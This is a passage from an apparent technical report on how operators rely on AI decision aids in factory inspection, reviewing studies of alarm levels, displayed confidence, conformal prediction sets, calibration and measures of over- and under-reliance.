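An operator who checks everything may still overrule a system that judges better. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students at Tel Aviv University in a simulated quality-control task where half the products were faulty. Each picture showed vertical bars whose length was an imperfect guide to whether a product was faulty. One second after the picture appeared, an aid displayed a red "Sort out" or a green "Pass", which was right 90% of the time for 40 students and 70% for the rest. Half of each group also learned after every decision whether it was right.

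Wiczorek and Meyer measured sensitivity, which is how well someone distinguishes good products from faulty ones, regardless of any bias towards one answer. The last column converts sensitivity to the accuracy of someone who makes both kinds of error equally often.

| Who decided | Sensitivity | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| Better aid alone | 2.60 | 90% |
| Students with the better aid, no feedback | 2.00 | 84% |
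| Students with the better aid and feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| Poorer aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Students with the poorer aid, no feedback | 1.60 | 79% |
| Students with the poorer aid and feedback | 1.61 | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone, and they would have scored higher by copying the aid. Feedback brought their scores close to the aid's. The poorer aid made students perform worse than they did without help, even when they received feedback.

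All the students had received feedback during 80 practice decisions with the aid, so a short training course may not be enough. Feedback in a factory usually comes later, if at all. An inspector who passes a flagged casting may never learn that it cracked in a customer's machine. A plant could still test some reviewed parts more thoroughly and show inspectors the results.

Students who were more confident in their own judgement did not use the aid less, which counts against overconfidence as an explanation. Wiczorek and Meyer think the students treated the task as teamwork and felt they should contribute something even when the aid was better, and take some of its advice even when it was worse. Wiczorek and Meyer advise pairing a person with an aid only when the two use different information. At the casting bench, the inspector has different information if they can turn the part over or measure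 a scratch with a depth gauge, but not if they only look at the same photograph as the aid.

### When extra alarm levels help

A likelihood alarm has levels that show how likely the alarm is to be true, which gives people a reason to treat some alarms differently from others. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared a likelihood alarm with an ordinary one. Participants reported more trust in the likelihood alarm and performed better with it, both at handling alarms and at their other task.

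*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, reports how often participants acted on each type of alarm. They acted on about 70% of ordinary alarms, 43% of which were true. The likelihood alarm divided the same alerts into red alarms, 88% of which were true, and yellow warnings, 29% of which were true. Participants acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings. They ignored more alerts in total than with the ordinary alarm, but mostly ones that were likely to be false.

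The later paper compared three systems in an experiment with 44 master's students, who couldn't check the alerts. Each system produced 68 alerts for 100 containers, and about 29 of those alerts were true. The last two columns are estimates that assume students couldn't tell true alerts from false ones within a level.

| System | Alerts acted on at each level | True alerts acted on | False alerts acted on |
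|---|---|---|---|
| Green and red | 38 of 68 red | 16 | 22 |
| Green, yellow and red | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 18 | 10 |
| Green, yellow, amber and red | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 | 9 |

Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, while the differences in missed faults were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for a safety benefit is therefore weaker than the fall in total errors suggests.

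The students with four levels acted on all but six of the red and amber alerts and ignored all but one of the yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that these students had mentally reduced the four levels to two, and that an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold would work just as well. If such an alarm sounded only for the 34 containers marked red or amber, about 68% of its alarms would be true, which is high enough for people to act on nearly all of them. They would then repair about 23 faulty containers, more than with any system in the table, even though the alarm would miss several faults that the others would flag.

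In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) found that, of the alarm systems they tested, only a four-level alarm and a strict two-level alarm improved sensitivity over an easily triggered two-level alarm. The strict alarm also led to the fewest missed faults.

The result holds only when people ignore many alerts, so it isn't a reason to always raise the threshold. If an ejector diverts every flagged casting and a reviewer inspects each one, a stricter threshold only means that more unfamiliar parts go unflagged. A strict threshold is easier to justify where a busy operator just glances at the flag, such as one on a control-room forecast.

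Studies in which people could also check an alert had mixed results. In the 2014 experiment, checking improved alarm handling with both systems but reduced performance in the other task only with the ordinary alarm, so the likelihood alarm combined with a check gave the best results. But Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no advantage for the likelihood alarm when checks were more demanding. One would expect alarm levels to be more useful in that case, because they show which alerts deserve a check. *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant* found that students in a simplified plant simulation performed better with three-state alarms than with two-state ones and trusted them more.

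Wickens and Colcombe tested 12 student pilots in each of two experiments and found no benefit from adding a third level to a two-level alarm (*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, 2007). The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. The two-level alarm was right about 75% of the time, and the three-level version added a "maybe" for aircraft passing at three or four miles.

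In the first experiment, the pilots detected conflicts equally well with both alarms but controlled the cursor slightly worse with three alarm levels. In the second, where the alarm produced more false alerts and fewer misses, three levels reduced detection accuracy when the cursor was hard to control.

Several features of the task left little for the middle level to improve. More than 70% of the two-level alerts were already true, so false alarms were no great problem for the pilots, who could also see the traffic themselves. Only about half of the "maybe" alerts were true, and they covered the aircraft that were hardest to judge, so a pilot who got one still had to study the display. In the chemical-plant experiments, by contrast, the warnings were mostly false, and students could save time by ignoring them.

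How often an aid is right may also affect whether operators heed its signals. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, analysed results from 18 graduate students who used an automated aid to search X-ray images of luggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students at each level. Each student judged 100 images with a two-level alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and 100 with a likelihood alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for judgements the aid was less sure of.

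When the students used the 90% aid, they did significantly worse with the likelihood alarm than with the two-level alarm. Their sensitivity with the likelihood alarm was 1.87, below the 2.56 the aid achieved alone. With the two-level alarm, they exceeded the aid by about 11%. Zhou concludes that likelihood alarms suit less reliable systems, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the differences at 70% and 80% were not statistically significant.

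The poor result at 90% is still puzzling. The two alarms made the same judgements, so a student who treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have lost nothing. Only about 16 of the 100 images got either of the less certain messages. Zhou suggests that these messages caused stress and confusion. The group had only six students, so one or two who misunderstood the messages could have shifted the average considerably. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, which makes the remaining students look better relative to the aid.

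Together, the experiments support using extra alert levels when most alerts are false, people are too busy to check them all, and the levels differ enough to justify different responses. A station could meet the last condition by sending strongly flagged castings to the bench and only recording weak flags. If a reviewer inspects every flagged casting, sorting the bench's queue by novelty score would provide much the same benefit, and nobody would need to learn what an amber alert means.

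### Experienced operators at work

Real control rooms are less orderly than these experiments. According to *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), by the American power-industry research institute EPRI, hundreds of alarms often sound in the first few minutes after a nuclear plant shuts down unexpectedly. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton et al., cites a 1972 study in which skilled operators faced seven alarms at once. The operators never seemed to use more than four of them and often used only one, relying on experience to choose which readings to check. This can be an efficient way to find a familiar fault, but operators working this way would probably skip a flag that an AI model's forecast is doubtful.

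Operators who clear most alarms outside emergencies without correcting anything, as at the pulp mill in the Chalmers thesis, may already know the cause, so their behaviour is not necessarily evidence of the cry-wolf effect. Unanswered alerts in air traffic control are not clear evidence of it either. Of 495 alerts about possible collisions, 45% were false, and control centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But there was no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or reacted to them late, and they often anticipated conflicts themselves.

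Experienced users may also judge a system differently from students. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed British railway signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes as they supervised software that sets train routes automatically. The signallers rarely switch the software off but often step in to force or prevent a particular decision. The strongest factor in their trust was how well they understood the software, whereas laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on how reliable and competent a system is.

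A likely reason is that railways only use software that is already very reliable, so reliability no longer explains why some signallers trust it and others don't. The software also doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience. A plant might therefore gain more from teaching operators what makes the novelty score rise than from another small improvement to the detector.

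Hospitals provide more direct evidence that false alarms reduce the value of an aid. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* followed about 3,000 patients who had a camera examination of the bowel. Two AI systems marked possible growths on the live image, much as a model might mark defects on a casting. Both systems detected every growth when tested on their own, but only the one with fewer false marks significantly increased the share of patients in whom doctors found a potentially precancerous growth. The systems may have differed in other ways, and the doctors were already good at finding growths without help.

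*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed research on sensors that alert nurses to a patient's condition. Of 48 studies that examined the alerts, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Staff sometimes ignored alerts or switched them off because there were too many. A nurse with several patients is in much the same position as the students with the extra coolant task, who could check but had little time to.

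Incident investigations describe the consequences of ignoring alarms, but they can't show how often operators ignore them without harm. Manzey and colleagues cite analyses that trace a significant number of accidents in aviation and process control to wrong responses to alarms. A safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) retells the fable of the boy who cried wolf and refers to a chemical release in 2010. It attributes many false alarms to faulty sensors and alarm limits set too close to normal conditions. It also warns of nuisance alarms, which report real but minor deviations that need no response and can hide an alarm that needs one.

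None of these observations comes from a factory inspection line. The bowel examinations are probably the closest comparison, because a trained person looks at a camera image that an AI system has marked. But a doctor examines each patient for several minutes, while a casting passes in three seconds.

### From alarms about events to flags about a model

Someone can check an alarm about a faulty container by looking inside. A flag on an unfamiliar input is harder to judge. If a sound casting has an odd reflection and the model correctly labels it "good", the detector was right to call the image unfamiliar, but an operator who inspects the part will remember the check as wasted. If 25 of the station's 45 correct flags are of this kind, the operator finds a wrong answer in only 20 of 244 flagged cases, or 8%, while engineers would count all 45 and calculate 18%. The cry-wolf effect probably depends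 on the operator's figure.

The right response is also different. In the chemical-plant experiments, complying with an alarm meant sending the container for rework, and students could check first to avoid doing so blindly. When a model flags an input as unfamiliar, the operator only needs to check it. It is therefore encouraging that the students tended to check even unreliable alarms. But their check always gave the right answer, while an inspector who sees a new kind of crack may not know whether it matters.

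The likelihood-alarm experiments come closest to testing flags about a model's limits. Zhou's "Warning" and "Possible safe" messages indicated that the aid was less certain, but students still did worse with the most reliable aid. However, these messages marked borderline cases. None of the experiments included an input unlike anything the aid was designed for, so they provide little evidence of how people respond to a "not recognised" message.

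The laboratory conditions also make it hard to apply the exact numbers to factories. At least 5% of the containers were faulty and 30% of Zhou's images contained a forbidden item, compared with 0.5% unfamiliar parts at the casting station. Most participants worked for about an hour, too little time to develop the habits of someone who has seen thousands of false flags, and they were playing for points. Manzey and colleagues note that acting on an alarm took only a few clicks, while a real response may take much more work, so operators may act less readily than the participants did. The broad pattern, that people respond less when most alerts are false and they have other work to do, is more likely to hold and also appears in hospitals.

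Research on industrial models that report uncertainty has begun to address how operators should respond. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends involving operators in development, or at least training them to interpret uncertainty. If neither is practical, it recommends a separate layer that flags estimates that may be unreliable. It also says operators who see a very uncertain estimate should activate a safety barrier rather than wait, with an independent emergency shutdown system as the last protection. This links the flag to a definite action, which the alarm research suggests is important. The approach suits a possible gas leak better than a casting line, where stopping for every doubtful image would be too expensive.

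Showing uncertainty can also make people less confident in their decisions without changing how well they decide. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found this drop in confidence in a test of forecasts for planning nurses' shifts. Participants' confidence was not significantly related to their performance, so a plant shouldn't judge a flag by asking operators how confident they feel.

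A plant could check whether operators heed the signals by recording what they do. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, examined whether logs of the process and of operators' actions could help predict correct responses to alarms, because operators may find eye trackers and brain-activity caps too intrusive for daily work. A casting station could log how long each flagged part stays under inspection and the verdict. Engineers could also slip castings they know are cracked onto the line and count how many of the flagged ones reviewers correctly reject. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, their true success rate could still be from about 68% to 99%, so the plant would need to repeat the test over several months and on different shifts.

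## When a displayed confidence helps and when it misleads

Unlike an alarm, a displayed confidence accompanies every output, so the operator has to decide each time how much weight to give it. An early experiment with pilots suggests that people can do this well. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, split 30 instructor pilots into two equal groups. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other received continual updates on its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. Its pilots also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response didn't work.

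An example shows why the updates could help. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in common situations, which are 80% of cases, and 45% of the time in the rest. It is right 85% of the time overall, and a pilot who knows only that figure will sensibly follow the aid every time. If the display shows when a rarer situation has arisen, the pilot can rely on their own judgement instead. If that judgement is right 70% of the time in those situations, the pilot and aid together can be right 90% of the time. The benefit disappears if the display gives the same number in both kinds of situation, or if the pilot does no better than the aid when the number is low.

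Later studies had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people's reliance matched the AI's correctness significantly better when they saw its confidence, while textual and visual explanations made little difference. Fröhlich and colleagues reviewed research in which a memory aid worked better when it showed its uncertainty, but confidence cues brought no clear improvement in a sonar task. Users of an automatic form-filler made more errors with a reliability indicator than without one.

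Few of these experiments involved factory workers. In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. They did better when the AI provided a heat map of the image, but the study did not test displayed confidence. Most of the evidence on confidence comes from online volunteers, who had less expertise than inspectors and less at stake.

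### A confident answer about an unfamiliar image

A model's confidence can be close to 100% on an input unlike anything in its training data. An operator inspecting a casting may therefore see "scratch, 98%" beside a crack and be discouraged from making a check that the casting needs. People don't necessarily become more careful with unfamiliar inputs on their own. Chiang and Yin found that people relied on a model more when inputs were unfamiliar, although it performed worse on them. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes this result as surprising.

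*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared several displays on familiar and unfamiliar images. Online, 600 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. The researchers had made 12 of the 16 unfamiliar to the network by adding heavy blur, snow or frost. One group had no AI. The second saw the network's top answer with its softmax share, and the third saw the top ten answers with their shares. The fourth saw a conformal set, a list of labels made long enough to include the right one about 95% of the time on familiar images.

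The table shows how often people chose the right label for unfamiliar images that were hard for the network. The columns divide the images by the length of their conformal sets, and all four groups labelled images of both kinds.

| Display | Shorter sets (30 labels on average) | Longer sets (91 labels on average) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | 52% |
| Top answer with its share | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten answers with their shares | 36% | 30% |
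| Conformal set | 45% | 51% |

People who saw one answer with a confidence number did worse than people who had no AI. The margins of error overlap slightly in the first column but not in the second. The conformal set was the best display for the images with shorter sets. For the other images, people who used it had to look through some 90 labels and did only as well as people working alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding the predictions may be better for images like these.

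The order was different for unfamiliar images that the network still handled well. On these images, people shown the top answer were right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for those shown ten answers and 80% for those shown a set. A rule that hides the answer on every unfamiliar input would therefore withhold some good advice, just as a perfect novelty detector rejects many correct answers.

Long lists also caused errors. When people with a conformal set mislabelled a familiar image, the right label was in the set 60% of the time. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) presents a more optimistic view of people's ability to use these sets. It also describes a stricter design by Straitouri and colleagues, in which experts can choose only from the set. That design could work well for borderline scratches, but it would guarantee a wrong answer for a crack if the model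 has no label for cracks.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against drawing general conclusions about the best coverage level or method from any one experiment. The warning matters for a factory, where the list of labels is much shorter than in the experiments. A casting model with three labels can return at most three, so the reviewer never has a long list to read. But a reviewer who sees a crack needs a way to record it when "crack" isn't one of the labels.

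### Scores that are too high or too low

A displayed confidence can also be wrong on ordinary inputs. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 126 people had to recognise which of three cities a photograph showed. They answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42, and only its average displayed confidence differed between them.

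| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | People who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 points | does not apply |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Shifting the displayed confidence by ten percentage points in either direction made people lose roughly 40% of the benefit they could have had from the AI. They accepted more wrong advice when the confidence was inflated and rejected more correct advice when it was lowered. Most people in both groups thought the numbers were appropriate.

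In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback on every practice task. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the miscalibration, but their decisions did not improve significantly. They came to distrust the AI's answers as well as its confidence percentages, so they also rejected good advice. Correcting the displayed confidence is therefore better than adding a label such as "this model tends to be overconfident".

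Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, got a more encouraging result from 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answer.

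| How the AI's confidence behaved | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a wrong answer | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence numbers that were too high or too low. They had much more trouble when confidence was reversed, meaning higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and 44% of the group shown reversed confidence still scored no more than 60% in the last 20 trials. A factory model's confidence is unlikely to be reversed overall, but it might be for one class, for example if reflections that look like scratches get higher scores than real scratches.

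Li and Steyvers described the learning with a short formula. If c is the displayed confidence and v is the chance of being right that a person reads into it, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to the displayed confidence. Participants started with averages of about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. After each result, both values change in proportion to the gap between v and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The change in w is also proportional to log(c / (1 − c)), so for the same gap, w changes more when the displayed confidence is further from 50%. Suppose someone with average starting values sees 90%, which they take as 89%, and the AI is wrong. With a learning rate of 0.2, they would take the next 90% as 75%.

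Under the formula, this may not happen at an inspection station, because b and w change only when the operator learns the outcome. The participants saw about 25 wrong answers in nine minutes, while an operator at the casting station would need half a shift to see 25 unfamiliar parts and may never find out what the model got wrong. The confidence displayed in the experiment was also unusually informative. An ideal observer could have used it to judge 97% of the answers correctly.

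A misleading number can also affect how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. For example, an inspector might be right 70% of the time but feel 80% sure. If the display usually shows 95%, the inspector's confidence may rise to 88%, making them even more overconfident. A display averaging 65% would happen to move the same inspector's confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

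Together, these experiments support using recent labelled parts from the same line to correct the scores before anyone sees them, and showing operators later test results for parts they have judged. This feedback is useful too, but the Singapore experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that it can't be the main defence against misleading scores.

### When the person and the model make the same mistakes

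Even a well-calibrated number may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had people predict from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The display expressed the model's confidence as how many times out of ten it would be right. People followed the model more when its confidence was above 80% and were more sceptical when it was below 60%. Without the scores, their trust did not vary from case to case. The scores changed behaviour as intended, but they did not make the person and the model together more accurate.

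This was because both tended to be wrong about the same people. The same can happen with scratches at the tolerance limit, unless the inspector has information the model lacks, such as a depth measurement.

Seeing a model's answer can make people more likely to repeat its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the system depended on human help for questions on which the model had low confidence. People who saw the model's two most likely answers to these questions adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the answers raised accuracy well above the baseline when the model was right, but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong.

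The same study also broke questions into smaller ones, which people answered without seeing the model's answer, and they did not show the same pattern of overreliance. At the casting bench, the reviewer could record whether the line branches and how deep it is before seeing that the model called it a scratch. The reviewer would spend a few more seconds on each part but give an independent opinion.

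Another proposed remedy, described in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), is to calibrate the list of options, or conformal set, on the cases that people are likely to get wrong. If inspectors regularly overlook hairline dents, for example, the software would have to make sure that "dent" appears in the set for parts that have them. This would require a record of the inspectors' errors, which few plants are likely to have.

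### Percentages and bands that people misread

People don't take a percentage at face value even when its definition is simple. The starting values that Li and Steyvers estimated imply that, before seeing any results, participants took a displayed 50% to mean about a 65% chance that the AI was right. An operator who reads numbers this way would accept outputs that the engineers meant to mark as equally likely to be right or wrong.

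According to Fröhlich and colleagues, whether uncertainty is presented in positive or negative terms has a considerable influence on the decision that follows. "Right 8 times out of 10" and "wrong 2 times out of 10" are the same forecast, but the second draws attention to the errors. A plant that wants operators to look for errors might use the negative wording for doubtful outputs, though it would have to check that this doesn't lead them to reject good ones.

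A percentage also needs to refer to a claim that can turn out true or false. The paper mill's display showed 42% confidence but did not define that claim. "About 4 in 10 forecasts like this are within one unit of the final brightness" would be clearer.

Operators can misread bands in a different way. If a mill makes one forecast an hour and the 90% band works as intended, the result falls outside it two or three times a day. Operators who take the edges as hard limits may conclude on the first day that the system is broken. Others may aim for a value just inside the band and treat it as safe. It isn't clear how often these misreadings lead to bad decisions. Marking the last 24 results on the same chart, including the misses, is a simple way to show what the band means.

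### When no warning appears

A detector that gives no warning can reassure people more than it should. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) describes a common assumption that machines are perfect, which people hold until they see how a machine behaves or get other evidence about it. Someone who assumes this will probably take the absence of a warning as proof that the output is right.

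An unlit lamp looks the same to the operator whichever detector is used, but how strongly it indicates a familiar part depends on the detector. With the casting station's detector, only about 0.05% of unflagged parts are unfamiliar, compared with 0.5% of all parts. If the detector instead caught only 12% of unfamiliar parts and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, as softmax thresholds did in some tests with new members of known categories, 0.46% of unflagged parts would be unfamiliar.

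In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested an image classifier that displayed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance". People had five seconds to decide whether to step in. Each person worked with two versions, both right 80% of the time. One version based its message on the classifier's softmax share. The other used a second network trained to predict whether the classifier's label was correct. With the second version, reported trust was about 40% higher and team performance about 5% better.

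The result suggests that a reassuring message helps more when a better estimate supports it. But the experiment had two rounds of only eight people each, all recruited at the company that developed the system. The images showed clear, single objects, so the experiment didn't test how people respond when the machine gives no help because an input is unfamiliar. Trust also rose much more than performance, which is a reason for caution because people may stop looking at the cases in which the reassurance is wrong.

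A plant can make the absence of a warning less misleading by labelling it "no flag" instead of "OK" or a green tick, which imply that something has confirmed the part. If the novelty check has crashed or is waiting for recalibration, the lamp should be grey, because an unlit lamp would look the same as a clean result. Operators also need to know about some of the detector's misses. A monthly notice that it overlooked 7 of 50 planted test parts would help them understand what "no flag" means better than a general reminder to stay alert.

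### A good record after conditions have changed

Weeks of correct outputs are good evidence that a model works under the conditions of those weeks. Problems start when the lamp, the material or the supplier changes but the operator still trusts the model as much as before. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, simulated this with a drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could inspect the picture themselves or leave it to the drone, which was faster. The drone was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints, but its reliability fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began.

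The picture darkened, thunder sounded, and an on-screen indicator showed the lower reliability, but people who had only these signs hardly changed their behaviour. Four other groups also received a cue each time the software detected that they were still relying on the drone too much. The table shows how often people inspected the pictures themselves and how often the final reports were correct during the storm.

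| Cue | Own inspections, good weather | Own inspections, storm | Correct reports, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Sentence | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The sentence, "This choice might not be a good idea," had the largest effect, perhaps because it referred to the decision rather than just to a danger. People were right about 86% of the time when they inspected the pictures themselves, so those without a cue could have gained a great deal by inspecting more of them. The differences in correct reports were not statistically significant, but the group with the sentence was significantly better than the group without a cue at telling roads with potholes from roads without.

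The effect may differ in a plant for several reasons. The analysis left out 78 of the 194 people who started because they steered the drone off course. The storm lasted only nine checkpoints, and Okamura and Yamada think people might have learned what the indicator meant if the storm had gone on longer. The software could also detect when people relied too much on the drone because the researchers had set its reliability themselves. A plant would have to estimate its model's reliability from a drift test or recent laboratory results, and would need to know how well its operators do without the model.

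More recent studies also suggest that displays of past performance can mislead people. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five studies with 1,074 participants. In one, people played chess with an AI whose quality dropped partway through. Their results fell sharply and then partly recovered as they adapted, although only ten trials followed the change. A display of past results could make the initial fall worse. *Engaging with AI* found signs that people who saw the AI's past performance relied on it more even when its answer was wrong.

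This is awkward for plants, since operators like to see a model's record. The sensible compromise is to show accuracy both since the last known change and over the whole period. After a supplier moves production, "no results yet for this material" is more useful than "94% over five years". Operators may also be less complacent than the drone volunteers. Ljungberg and Kjellberg cite research in which operators found automation helpful during stable operation but often trusted it less during disturbances. Slower changes are probably the greater danger, because nobody at the station notices them.

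Liu proposes measuring the damage by comparing people's performance after the change with their performance before it:

R = 1 − average of (1 − q/q₀)

Here q₀ is a person's accuracy before the model got worse and q is their accuracy in each period afterwards. Any period with accuracy at or above q₀ counts as no loss. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time before the change and 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in the next three weeks. The losses are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.11, so R is 0.78. A reviewer who stays at 60% throughout gets 0.67, even though both had the same worst week. A plant could test two versions of a display in a training simulator and keep the one with the higher score.

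Besides that score, the plant should measure operators' accuracy while the model is working well. In an art task that Liu analysed, people who resisted misleading advice better tended to do worse when the advice was right. A display could therefore score well in the test merely because it makes people distrust all of the model's advice.

### Confidence that a language model puts into words

When an assistant tells an operator "I'm quite sure the valve is stuck", the model generates "quite sure" in the same way as the rest of the sentence, so the phrase may not reflect any calculation of how likely the answer is to be right. The phrase is also vague. One reader may take it to mean 70% and another 95%, which makes its calibration hard to check.

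*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues in which people answering trivia questions could accept a language model's answer or look it up. They relied heavily on the model whether or not its wording expressed certainty. People therefore seem to take a plain statement such as "the torque is 40 newton metres" as a sign of confidence, much as they would an unlit warning lamp.

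A standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes is weak because it is the same under every answer. It is only a general reminder to be careful, and people who use the assistant many times a day can't look up every answer. A better warning would come from software outside the model. If the assistant gives the same instruction in only four of ten repeated answers, the software can add "answers to this question vary, check page 12 of the manual". Like the sentence in the drone experiment, this warning is about a particular decision and includes what to do instead.

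A percentage in the text would not solve the problem by itself, because it could be just as unfounded as "quite sure" while looking more exact.

### Reported trust and measured decisions

Many studies of confidence displays ask people how much they trust the system, which is easier than measuring whether they trust it at the right times. Their answers can fail to show whether that trust is well placed. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, people with the underconfident AI adopted 40% of its advice and people with the overconfident one adopted 70%, but their trust scores on a questionnaire did not differ significantly. A plant that relied only on the questionnaire would have concluded that the miscalibration was harmless.

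Surveys can't establish whether users' trust is well calibrated by asking them directly. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted their AI more also tended to believe that their trust matched its performance. Rehman notes that this is only their own judgement. Someone who trusts a bad model completely could give the same answers.

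People's confidence in their own decisions is no better a guide. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 50% after seeing an AI's prediction. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have done far better by copying it. Better self-assessment doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In another study that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial on logical reasoning helped people assess their own performance more accurately, but their results in the challenging condition stayed about the same.

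Two simple measures are more informative than any of these ratings. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures reliance only where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switch to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that they refuse. Suppose an inspector disagrees with the model on 100 castings, and the model is right about 60 of them. If the inspector switches to the model's answer on 45 of those 60, under-reliance is 25%. If the inspector also switches on 10 of the other 40, over-reliance is 25%. To calculate both, the plant only needs to record the inspector's answer before the model's appears and find out later which was right.

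### Whether hiding the uncertainty would be better

Leaving the confidence number out can also mislead people. In the census experiment, people who saw no scores trusted good and bad predictions alike, and the pilots who knew only one overall figure stalled more often. Lucas and colleagues' point about assumed perfection applies to a screen that just says "scratch". Ljungberg and Kjellberg warn that hidden uncertainty can lead people who aren't AI specialists to rely too much on wrong recommendations.

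It is harder to tell whether a badly calibrated percentage is worse than none, because the city-photograph experiment had no group that saw the AI's advice without one. People's accuracy rose by 6.5 to 7.2 points even with badly calibrated percentages, but the experiment did not measure how much it would have risen with the advice alone.

In the experiment with unfamiliar images, people did worst when they saw a single answer, or a list that usually lacked the right one, for images the network could not handle. Because the answers misled them, a station might avoid the dilemma by withholding the answer while still showing that the input is doubtful. On the casting line, the crack would appear as "not recognised, inspect by hand", with no label or percentage. A borderline scratch could appear as "good or scratch, measure the depth".

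Percentages are most useful where operators see many outcomes and have time to compare them, as with a daily laboratory check on a kappa forecast. The plant also needs enough recent, labelled cases to confirm that predictions shown at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The shaver station's 24 test images were too few to confirm this. A line with so few cases would do better to show a plain flag with an instruction instead of a percentage.

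## What laws and standards require

A model's purpose mostly determines whether its supplier must build in a warning for unfamiliar inputs. In the European Union, almost no rule on such warnings covers a camera that sorts out scratched castings. But an American plant that uses a model to report its emissions needs a plan for detecting inputs outside the approved range and alerting the operator.

### When the EU AI Act treats a factory model as high-risk

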